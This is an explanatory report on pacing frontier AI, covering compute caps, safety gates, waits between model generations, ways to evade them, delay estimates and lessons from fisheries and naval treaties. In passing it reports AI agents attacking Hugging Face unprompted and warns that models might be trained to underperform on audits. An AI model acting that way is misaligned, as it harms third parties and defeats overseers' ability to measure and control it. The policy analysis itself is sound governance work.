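# Measures that would slow frontier AI without pausing it, and the evidence on them

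## What does slowing AI without a pause mean, and how would anyone know it worked?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), pacing means deliberately setting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping them. Governments could do this by limiting the computing power used for research, by requiring proof of safety before a developer takes its next step, or less directly through liability, insurance, trade and planning law. Companies could also agree among themselves to go slower. These measures target frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given date and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of the measures are new to AI or exist only as proposals, so much of the evidence comes from older fields such as medicines, nuclear power and fisheries.

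### Where capability comes from

Compute is the computing that chips do. Developers use it to train models, to run experiments before training, and to serve customers. They measure the size of a training run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that newly added AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

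Developers also find methods that get the same capability from less compute. This algorithmic progress multiplies the effect of adding chips, so a company that doubles its chips and halves the compute needed for a given result can work as if it had four times the chips. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks (standard tests). That figure reflects both cheaper computing and better methods, but it shows why a cap on chips alone would not necessarily stop capability from rising.

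Inference, which means running a trained model for customers or inside the company, is also getting more efficient. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold, while raw compute capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

Companies now use their own models for AI research, so inference feeds back into development. This is one form of internal deployment, which is a company's use of its own model, for research or other purposes, before or without public release. OpenAI's researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, write that companies appear to use their best models for weeks to months before the public gets them. When AI systems help build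 their more capable successors, people in the field call this recursive self-improvement. A rule that covers only public release does not restrict companies from using their models internally in this way.

### How fast AI is moving

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that feature had improved by 6 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026.

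In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. Steady growth of 14 points a year from the June score would have given about 168. The jump may mean that AI is speeding up its own development, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is one data point.

The companies' own reports are mixed. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October OpenAI's agents completed without human help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

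Those are measures of tasks, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind them because research has other bottlenecks. Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but The Rundown AI notes that the company's compute also grew, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from the agents.

Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of whether AI is speeding up its progress. In October, the company had found no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, then described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Outside evaluators may not settle the matter soon, because METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving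 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### From an open letter to draft principles

On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, and they asked the US government to back international work on the technical methods and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. As Stan (2026) stressed in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, the signatories wanted the option to slow down later and did not propose using it yet.

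By September, some leaders at AI companies wanted to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing course that month. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. Amodei offered to give outside evaluators the kind of access Anthropic's employees have, and called for coordination among companies and governments.

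### Slowing, pausing and three ways to pace

Pacing AI means setting the rate of progress, whereas a pause stops progress and leaves open how to resume. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) compares pacing to flattening a curve, with development going faster when security and resilience are adequate and slower when institutions cannot keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for less speed but rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable."

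The difference between slowing AI and pausing it can be a matter of degree. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a rule that companies must devote a minimum share of their compute to outside customers. A 70% minimum would slow research, and raising it to 100% would amount to a pause because no compute would remain for training, though people could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

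Leicht divides pacing into three kinds and thinks a lasting policy would combine them.

Input limits cap the resources, such as compute, that go into AI development. In the AI Futures Project's example, 70% of compute would serve customers, 25% would go to safety research that companies must publish, and the remaining 5% would go to making models more capable. How much delay this would cause depends on modelling assumptions. Leicht sees the appeal of such limits, since compute is easy to measure and a cap is easy to agree on, but expects companies to game them fairly easily.

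Safety gates are standards that a developer must meet before a next step such as training, internal use or release. One example would be a licence for training runs above a compute threshold, the amount of training compute at which legal duties begin. Staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step, can also work as a gate. The AI Futures Project suggests that independent assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and that government set a monthly maximum. The delay from a gate can range from almost nothing, if a company passes at once, to a complete stop, if it cannot pass.

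Speed limits cap how much capability may grow in a given period. A simple way to approximate such a cap is to make companies wait between model generations. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to improve the next one, and that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project suggests a stricter version, in which only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could assist with AI research. Such a rule would be a small burden if AI contributes little to research, so sceptics of recursive self-improvement have less reason to object.

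Other measures act on speed without naming one:

- Liability makes developers pay for harm their models cause, which gives them a reason to test for longer or hold a model back.
- Compulsory insurance turns expected harm into a premium, and an insurer's refusal of cover can block a project.
- Export controls deny chips to developers in particular countries, and so slow those countries alone.
- Siting rules restrict where and how quickly companies can build data centres, and with them the supply of compute.

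These tools can also restrict uses of AI they aren't aimed at. Fist and Khan object that a proposed ban on data centres would slow AI research but also withhold compute from every other use of AI. Not every AI safety law is a pacing measure. Leicht notes that someone could want strict safety standards without slowing frontier AI, or want to slow it with hardly any safety standards.

### The case for slowing and the case against

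Supporters of slowing AI mostly want more time. Amodei thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from that year's models. They can learn much more from current models, and in Amodei's view, an extra year or two of work on them before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Leicht argues that institutions need time to keep up. Legislators struggle if passing a bill takes longer than a model generation, and defenders against cyberattack struggle if they are still adapting to one model's abilities when a freely downloadable equivalent appears. Leicht adds that technology enthusiasts also have a reason to support a moderate slowdown now, because it might prevent a panicked crackdown later.

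The strength of this case depends heavily on whether automated research will accelerate progress. Fist and Khan acknowledge that shortages of compute or data could keep capabilities growing at about today's rate. They would prepare the tools now and use them only if the risks turn out to be serious.

The main drawback is that benefits arrive later. Amodei acknowledges this in the essay proposing a slowdown, citing the death of Amodei's father from a disease that became curable a few years later. Fist and Khan reply that limits on automating AI research need not slow innovation overall, because talent and compute could move to applying AI in other fields. That is plausible for compute, which can serve customers instead, but it offers less to people waiting for a discovery that needs a better model.

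Another worry is that Chinese rivals could catch up if a slowdown bound only American companies. In Epoch AI's data, the Chinese developer Moonshot scored 157 on the ECI with Kimi K3 in July 2026, a level OpenAI had passed in March. On cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best model with downloadable weights six to seven months behind the best closed ones. A one-year slowdown could use up a lead of that size. The AI Futures Project answers that Chinese companies would slow down too, since they would have weaker American models to steal or distil (distilling means training a model on a stronger one's outputs). This would lengthen the lead only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American models.

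凤凰网's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the September appeals, describes critics who suspect that leading companies want rules as a "regulatory moat", since large companies can afford compliance while smaller competitors and open-source projects face a higher barrier. The criticism has force whatever the companies' motives, because a rule can both reduce risk and protect incumbents.

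### Four outcomes and a missing comparison

A measure meant to slow AI can have at least four outcomes. It can slow development itself. It can displace the restricted work to a place, company or form that the rule does not cover. It can delay only public access while the developer continues its work. Or companies can evade it by hiding the work, relabelling it or staying just below the rule's threshold.

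Take an invented country whose best model scores 170 on the ECI, with the best foreign model at 160. Both would gain 14 points over the next year. The country now caps research compute, and a year later the scores might look like this:

| Outcome | Best model on sale at home | Best model inside home companies | Best model abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 184 | 184 | 174 |
| Development slowed | 177 | 177 | 174 |
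| Displacement | 177 | 177 | 184 |
| Only access delayed | 177 | 184 | 174 |
| Evasion | 184 | 184 | 174 |

Someone who looked only at models on sale at home would see the same 7-point shortfall, equal to six months of progress, in three of the five rows. Telling the rows apart therefore requires access to unreleased models. The AI Futures Project wants auditors to have that access, and warns that companies might train models to underperform on the tests. Full evasion produces the same scores as no cap, and only an inspection of the accounts would reveal it, for example by finding experiments booked as customer service.

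The "no cap" row is harder to establish, because nobody can observe it once a cap is in force. If late chip deliveries would have held growth to 7 points anyway, the cap had no effect. If progress had been about to speed up to 20 points a year, the cap reduced growth by 13 points, or nearly eight months of progress at that rate.

Even the past trend is uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the last acceleration to April 2024 and estimated it at 90%, while the later figures of 6 and 14 points imply more than a doubling. When Epoch AI tried four metrics, reasoning models improved two to three times faster on most of them, but an index built from a coding test showed no acceleration.

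*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running thread begun in 2024, separates the trend by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, each only once. Many people credit Anthropic's jump to coding agents, but nostalgebraist suspects that the company adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. If a rule had slowed Anthropic from late 2025, a comparison of its progress before and after the rule could still have shown the pace doubling.

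## How much delay would limits on research computing buy?

Estimates of the delay range from a few months to several years. They come from mathematical models, because no frontier company has yet worked under a cap on research compute. Much of the variation is due to the kind of limit. A one-off cut to a company's research causes a roughly fixed delay, while slower growth in compute causes a delay that gets longer every year.

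### Minimum shares, a cap and an audit

The AI Futures Project's minimum shares of compute for customers and published safety research would leave 5% for capability research, meaning the experiments, training runs and AI labour that make models more capable. Auditors with wide access inside each company would check that compute recorded as serving customers was used for that. For safety research, they would only need to check that the company had published the code and results. Publication removes most of the reason to cheat, because a company that did capability research on this compute would pay for all of the work and share the benefit with its competitors. But researchers may avoid running safety tests on production code if the code then becomes public. The group would start with a safety share of about 5%, allow some redactions, and raise the share once the rules worked.

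Requiring a minimum share of compute for safety research doesn't necessarily slow AI development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) shows with an economic model that if the extra safety compute is taken from customers, every capability arrives on the same date as before. In the model, only a cut to capability research causes delay. Safety research can still reduce risk without a delay. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, early safety research using compute taken from customers lowers the chance to 51%.

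In November, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed capping capability research directly. Companies would first have to show how they use their compute, in four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what type of chip and for how long. For jobs that run a model, the log also records which model it was and whether the output feeds into training.
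2. It converts hours on different chips into a common unit, then sorts the jobs into capability work and everything else, using both AI and human reviewers. It estimates idle chips separately.
3. It publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability work.
4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

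Companies would at first include the disclosure in the safety framework they publish under SB 53, California's frontier AI law. Dean and Larsen want to move it quickly to documents that carry real liability for false statements, such as financial reports.

In one illustration, the share of a company's compute used for capability research falls from 64% to 19%, and the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. People would get more use of existing models and wait longer for better ones.

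*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every other pacing rule also needs verified records of how companies allocate their compute, because a company could use chips that auditors cannot see to break any rule. For example, a ban on using a new model for research would have little effect if the company could run that model in an undeclared data centre.

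### Speed limits set by a score or a calendar

A government could also tie the limit to measured capability. The AI Futures Project suggests tracking the ECI, including the scores of unreleased models, and adjusting the minimum shares in response. If the target were 7 points a year and the best model gained 10, the government would raise the customer minimum. But scores rise in jumps, so a regulator might discover a breach only after the company had trained the model. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, scored 12 points more than Claude Fable 5 had five months earlier.

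A score on an index can also trigger a fixed duty. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) wants companies to promise 25% of their compute to safety before they reach 205 points. At 14 points a year, the record would rise from 174 in November to 205 in early 2029. ptd concedes that this is late, because the AI Futures Project's model puts AI that outperforms top human experts in virtually every field at about 210.

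Amodei proposes limits based on time instead. The November essay lists speed limits, chiefly a wait between model generations, among five principles for legislation. Parekh notes that safety and security teams could use the model from the first day. Another principle would block training or deployment above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match.

A waiting period delays research by less than its full length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. If the new model makes research s times as fast, a wait of W days delays research by W × (1 − 1/s) days. With a 20% speedup, Anthropic's 14-day wait delays research by a little over two days per model, and the 90 days at the top of Amodei's proposed range would delay it by 15.

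Even if a new model doubled the pace, the delays would be only 7 and 45 days. Doubling is probably too high an estimate for current models. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. But that compares AI help with none, and older models would remain available during the wait. Amodei defends the wait less as a way to delay progress than as a way to prevent a new model from immediately starting work on the next one. Anthropic's other step, postponing the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, is a longer delay, though its researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime.

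elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate a compute cap as about equal to, or slightly better than, rules that keep newer models out of research for months. They would ideally combine the two, since the cap slows work at once and the other rule has more effect later.

### What slower growth of compute would do

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how AI capability would progress if compute grew more slowly than it has. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes 50% of the time. This horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

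Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic progress. In the second equation, A grows faster with more compute for experiments, E, and a positive β means that new ideas get harder to find as methods improve.

Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of methods, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. For that rate to hold steady, A^β must grow as fast as E^λ, so methods grow at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, the two equations combine into

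growth rate of Y = c × growth rate of research compute

The constant c combines how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute with the additional effect of better methods. If compute's growth rate halves, the time horizon's growth rate halves too. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, reaching tasks 16 times as long takes four doublings, or 28 months. At half the growth rate, it takes 56 months.

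c is constant only if a given percentage increase in training compute raises the time horizon by the same percentage at every scale. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share nearly the same methods. If c is constant, a plot of time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should show a straight line for each family, with the same slope. A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation within the families, and 94.9% after an adjustment for models with an inefficient balance of size and training data.

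The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two families and flattens somewhat at the top of that range. Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them, and they do not treat the test as decisive.

OpenAI's own spending forecasts have compute growth slowing from about 2028. Under those forecasts, the model predicts that AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow years. The slowdown in these forecasts comes from a company running short of money for chips, but a legal limit on the growth of research compute would cause delays in the same way.

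The trend has since steepened. ptd cites an Epoch AI rule of thumb that one doubling of the time horizon used to correspond to about 5 ECI points. The recent 14 points a year would then mean a doubling about every 4.3 months. At that pace, halving compute growth would delay a 16-fold increase in the time horizon by 17 months instead of 28. Unless research compute also began to grow much faster, the change means c has risen, and the original projections need redoing.

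A bigger weakness is the assumption that compute limits research and labour does not. This rules out a runaway improvement in methods without more chips, the case that most worries many supporters of pacing. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the second equation. Halving the growth of compute then still halves progress if labour growth slows along with it, but not if labour keeps growing at its old rate.

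Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that puts rough numbers on this:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Halving compute while labour stays the same cuts progress by 27%. If the work is done by AI agents running on the same chips, the cut also halves labour, and progress halves. Dean and Larsen's cap covers compute for agents that work on capability, though companies could get more work out of each chip as inference becomes more efficient.

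Tadepalli also disputes METR's estimate that AI labour accounts for 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. After allowing for the growth of research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, which makes a limit on that compute look more effective.

### What a one-off cut would do

A cap expressed as a percentage does not slow the growth of compute. It cuts research once, and the smaller share then grows with the company. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a formula for the resulting delay. The model starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period:

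dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is the company's compute, and x is the share it spends on capability research. The term φ(F) represents the help that better models give to research. Gan sets ε at 1/2, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace.

To find the finishing date, divide both sides by φ(F) and add up the result over the whole period. The left side becomes a fixed total of research effort that every company needs, fast or slow. Setting a slower company's total equal to that of a full-speed company gives

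e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

Here T₀ is the finishing time at the usual research share x₀, and T is the finishing time at the lower share x. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months. With ε at 1/2, research effort doubles every twelve months, so γ is (ln 2)/12 per month. T₀ is 18 months and x₀ is 50%.

With those inputs, e^(γT₀) is 2^(18/12), or 2.83, and subtracting 1 leaves 1.83. Halving research compute, to a 25% share, multiplies this by the square root of 2, giving 2.59. Adding back the 1 gives 3.59, which 2^(T/12) reaches after 22.1 months, only about four months later than the original 18.

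In this model, each halving of a company's research compute can put it at most six months behind, however long the period lasts, because compute doubles every six months and so returns to its earlier level six months after the cut. The table gives Gan's 22.1 months alongside results from the same equation for other limits.

| Limit on capability research | Months to finish | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
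| None (50% of compute) | 18.0 | 0 |
| Share cut to 25% | 22.1 | 4.1 |
| Share cut to 15% | 25.4 | 7.4 |
| Share cut to 5% | 33.1 | 15.1 |
| Share stays at 50%, compute doubles every 12 months instead of 6 | 22.5 | 4.5 |
| Share stays at 50%, research compute stops growing | 31.7 | 13.7 |
| Research cut to 15% of starting compute, then no growth | 57.8 | 39.8 |

Halving the share and halving the growth rate add nearly the same delay to work that would take 18 months at full speed, but the delays differ more over longer periods. If the work would take 36 months at full speed, halving the share would add 5.4 months and halving the growth rate would add 16.1. The last row suggests that the delay also depends heavily on whether the cap is a percentage or a fixed amount. A company limited to 15% of its compute finishes in about two years, but one limited to a fixed amount equal to 15% of its starting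 compute needs nearly five.

In the blog version of their proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, their term for a rapid run of AI-driven improvement, by a year. Gan's formula gives 7.4 months for the same share. Changing two inputs to the formula closes most of the gap. If capability research starts at 64% of compute, as in Larsen and Dean's illustration, the delay is about nine months. If compute also grows 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, the delay is about eleven months. The 2.5-fold rate is Epoch AI's estimate for newly added capacity.

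That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the two calculations share a starting point and so could share a mistake. Gan takes the 18-month period from the AI Futures Project's worked example, which the group offered as an illustration, and assumes the values of ε and compute growth.

A different assumption about AI research moves the forecast dates by more than the cap would. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) uses a model, adapted from the AI Futures Project's, in which AI improves only slowly at judging whether a research result has real value. In that model, AI that outperforms top experts arrives in February 2029 even without a cap, compared with the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027.

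A constant percentage also puts most of the delay too early, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. The group most wants extra months near the end, when the systems are more dangerous and also more useful for safety research. Under Gan's equation, the first half of the capability gain takes about 15 months at full speed and the second half about three. A 15% share adds nearly seven months to the first half but less than three weeks to the second. A cap that tightened as capability rose would put more of the delay near the end.

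### Ways around a cap

The obvious way to evade a cap is to relabel capability research. This can be hard to dispute, because a project to make a model more reliable, for example, may make it both safer and more capable. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out that counting everything a company does as capability work would be simple and hard to game, but would leave no room for safety research or serving customers. They therefore exempt some activities and count doubtful cases as capability work.

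Dean and Larsen accept that their basic disclosure system could not withstand the pressure of a real slowdown. They think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If that meant six percentage points of a company's compute, all of it used for hidden capability research, a 15% cap would really be 21%. Gan's formula would then give a delay of 5.2 months instead of 7.4, a serious loss, though most of the delay would remain. Dean and Larsen worry most about misclassified work and research on computers outside the company's own accounts.

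Companies could also get around a limit on research computing by using the computing that serves customers. A company could train on its customers' conversations, or have an outside firm generate training data with its public model and sell the data back. In August, the AI Futures Project proposed making companies agree to do neither. The November proposal counts customer compute as capability work if the results feed into training, which adds two percentage points in its illustration. Auditors will find this hard to check where customers have paid for a service that keeps no data, because the logs then record how much text the model handled but not its content.

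A more basic problem is that researchers short of compute have a stronger reason to find methods that use less of it. To address this, Lifland proposes restricting all research compute, not just large training runs. If a rule delays only the training runs, researchers keep finding better methods in small experiments, and rivals may steal them. Capability then jumps when the next approved run uses the accumulated methods. Capping experiments slows the discovery of new methods, although people can still think of improvements without running many tests.

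### Catching up after the cap

When a cap ends, a company still has the chips it bought during the cap. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates that if compute quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late can repeat the full-speed path with one eighth of its compute instead of one half. If it went back to using half, it would progress faster than on the original path.

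A company could make up part of the delay after a temporary cap ended. Suppose a company in Gan's scenario works under a 15% cap for twelve months and then returns to 50%. When the cap ends, it is about 4.4 months behind where it would have been. It then moves faster at each capability level than an uncapped company did, because it has more compute by the time it gets there. It finishes after 20.6 months instead of 18, so catching up cuts the delay by about two fifths, to 2.6 months.

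That calculation leaves out any methods that researchers worked out during the cap but lacked the compute to use, and these would speed the catch-up. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives a reason to expect less catching up, which is that impressive systems attract researchers to the field, so a period without such systems also loses the progress those researchers would have made. Impressive systems could instead slow progress if they frightened people into restricting AI.

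The problem grows with the length of the restriction. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), two countries pause while their compute keeps growing. If the country behind broke the agreement at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but after two years it would need only 5.7 months. The AI Futures Project has proposed mutually assured destruction of compute to deter a sprint if a long international agreement collapses, but considers this less important for a short domestic cap. Larsen and Dean think the year of delay from their own proposal would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to set up a more lasting regime.

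## What happened when other fields capped inputs?

Fishing, naval construction and motor racing have all had rules that capped the inputs competitors could use without restricting the competition itself. These cases are imperfect guides to a cap on research compute, but some of the rules lasted for decades, long enough to see where competitors redirected their effort.

### The shrinking halibut season

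Managers of the Pacific halibut fisheries off Alaska and British Columbia limit the total catch each year. Until the 1990s, they enforced the limit mainly by restricting the number of days boats could fish. Each boat's share of the catch therefore depended on how fast it fished.

In *The Effect of Introducing Individual Harvest Quotas Upon Fleet Capacity*, Munro uses a simple model to explain why such a fishery attracts too many boats. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the total catch is worth $100 million in future profits, a boat costs $1 million, and 20 boats could catch all the fish. With 20 boats, each owner makes $5 million on a $1 million boat, so other people buy boats and join. They keep joining until there are 100 boats, when each owner's share just covers the price of a boat. The extra 80 boats cost $80 million and add nothing to the catch.

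In 1979 Canada tried to prevent this in British Columbia by issuing only 435 licences, but failed. By 1990 far more of the licensed boats were fishing than in 1980, and their owners had fitted better gear, which the licences did not restrict. The first four columns below come from Munro's figures, and the last is the catch divided by boats and open days.

| Year | Active boats | Open days | Catch (million lb) | Catch per boat per open day (lb) |
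|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 333 | 65 | 5.7 | 261 |
| 1985 | 363 | 22 | 9.6 | 1,201 |
| 1990 | 435 | 6 | 8.6 | 3,283 |
| 1991 (quotas begin) | 433 | 214 | 7.2 | 78 |
| 1996 | 281 | 245 | 9.5 | 138 |

Between 1980 and 1990 the number of boats grew by 31%, while the catch per boat per open day grew more than twelvefold. Better gear explains only part of that increase. Halibut were also more plentiful by 1990, and a crew with six days to fish uses nearly all of that time.

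Alaska had no cap on licences, and its season shrank even further. It lasted about 125 days in 1975, 25 days in 1980 and two or three days by the late 1980s, according to *Development and Evolution of the Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fisheries* (Kotlarov, 2018). The regional fishery council voted for a three-year freeze on new entrants, but the US government rejected it, partly because the White House budget office argued that a freeze would not end the race for fish. British Columbia's experience suggests the budget office was right.

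A very short season does not prove that most of the boats were surplus. Hartley and Fina point out in *Changes in Fleet Capacity Following the Introduction of Individual Vessel Quotas* that about 70% of Alaska's halibut boat owners also landed other species, and that halibut brought in less than a quarter of their revenue. But the race to catch fish was dangerous. According to openparliament.ca, a witness told Canadian members of parliament that nine boats sank and three people died in a storm during one opening, probably in 1987.

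The limit on fishing days restrained the fleet's total catch, but only because managers kept tightening it. In British Columbia, managers cut the season by about 90% in ten years and still could not keep the catch within its limit.

### A quota for each boat

In 1991 Canada gave each licensed halibut boat a fixed percentage of the total catch. Fishing faster no longer brought an owner more fish, and the season went from six days to 214 in one year. Alaska did the same in 1995, and its season ran from 15 March to 15 November, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Season Dates for Fishing under the Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program* (2024).

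The total halibut catch was already limited, and quotas then capped each boat's output as well. In parts of Alaska, the fleet had exceeded the limit by up to 7.6% before quotas, but Kotlarov found that its catch has since averaged 6% below the limit. Deaths at sea also fell. Lost and abandoned gear had killed about 1.8 million pounds of halibut a year, and that dropped to 180,000 pounds once crews had time to recover their lines.

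Quotas did not automatically remove surplus boats. For the first two years, British Columbia banned quota trading for fear that a few owners would buy up the fishery, and the number of active boats hardly changed. After owners were allowed to lease quota to one another in 1993, the number fell from 431 to 281 in four years. In the province's sablefish fishery, where the government allowed leasing from the start, the number of active boats fell from 47 to 30 in the first year. Munro could not establish what happened to the idle boats. Some may have moved to fisheries without quotas, and a pacing rule for AI risks similar displacement.

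The prospect of quotas also made the race worse for a while. Fishers expected the government to base shares on past catches, so some of them kept fishing at a loss to build a record. Alaska's council limited this by not counting anything caught after 1990. A cap set as a percentage of each AI company's past compute would create the same incentive to use more compute before the cap took effect.

Quotas also did not guarantee plenty of fish. Kotlarov reports that the halibut stock was still near its historic low more than 20 years later, partly because individual fish were growing more slowly, for reasons biologists do not yet understand.

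### How quickly a fixed cap weakens

Fisheries scientists call the yearly gain in each boat's fishing power effort creep, or technological creep. It comes from better engines, nets, sonar and satellite navigation, among other things. Its effect on a cap follows from one equation:

fishing pressure = catching efficiency × fishing effort

Effort here means something a manager can count, such as boat-days. If efficiency rises by g a year and the manager holds effort constant, fishing pressure rises at the same rate. To keep pressure level, the manager has to divide the permitted effort by (1 + g) every year.

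Estimates of g differ. The review *Technological development in fisheries management* puts the average at 3.2% a year. Researchers at the University of British Columbia analysed more than 50 studies and arrived at about 2%, according to ENN's *New technology allows fleets to double fishing capacity*. *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* gives an average of 3.5%, with 1.4% for industrial fleets and 5% for small-scale ones. The table shows how each rate would affect a cap.

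| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until a boat's fishing power doubles | Days that equal 100 of today's, ten years on |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (industrial fleets) | 50 | 87 |
| 2% (analysis of over 50 studies) | 35 | 82 |
| 3.2% (review average) | 22 | 73 |
| 5% (small-scale fleets) | 14 | 61 |

These rates look small, and managers often ignore them, but over longer periods they can outweigh all other factors. *A coupled human-Earth model perspective on long-term trends* simulates the world's fisheries and finds that technical progress of roughly 5% a year was the main driver of growth in catches in the 20th century. Efficiency growing at that rate increases more than tenfold in fifty years.

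Halibut boats in British Columbia increased their daily catch by about 29% a year during the 1980s, far more than any of these averages. That figure also reflects more abundant fish and crews racing against a deadline, whereas the averages cover only technology. Crews short of fishing days, like researchers short of compute, have more reason to use what they have efficiently, so the ordinary rate of progress may understate how quickly a cap will weaken. Algorithmic progress in AI is already much faster than effort creep.

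### Fewer battleships, more cruisers

Rivals under a cap can keep competing by making better use of the capped input. They can also switch to something the cap doesn't cover, as the great naval powers did after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

In the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships, battlecruisers and aircraft carriers. They capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines at 10,000 tons per ship but did not limit their number, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. Japan accepted a smaller battleship fleet than the American or British one. Its naval minister, Katō Tomosaburō, reasoned that the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet in return, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

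The limit on battleships had a lasting effect. At a second conference in London in 1930, the powers agreed not to start the replacement battleships that the first treaty would have let them begin between 1931 and 1936. The treaty text, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, made an exception for some French and Italian ships that were already due.

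Wikipedia's *Washington Naval Treaty* describes how the largest cruiser the treaty permitted, 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, was also the smallest that any navy was willing to build. The powers then competed in building cruisers of exactly that type. Pen & Sword Books' *Warships After Washington* includes unusually large destroyers and submarines among the designs the treaty influenced. The cap on aircraft carriers was looser. Under the official text from Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1924), each power could replace its existing carriers whatever their age, and could build two of up to 33,000 tons instead of the usual 27,000.

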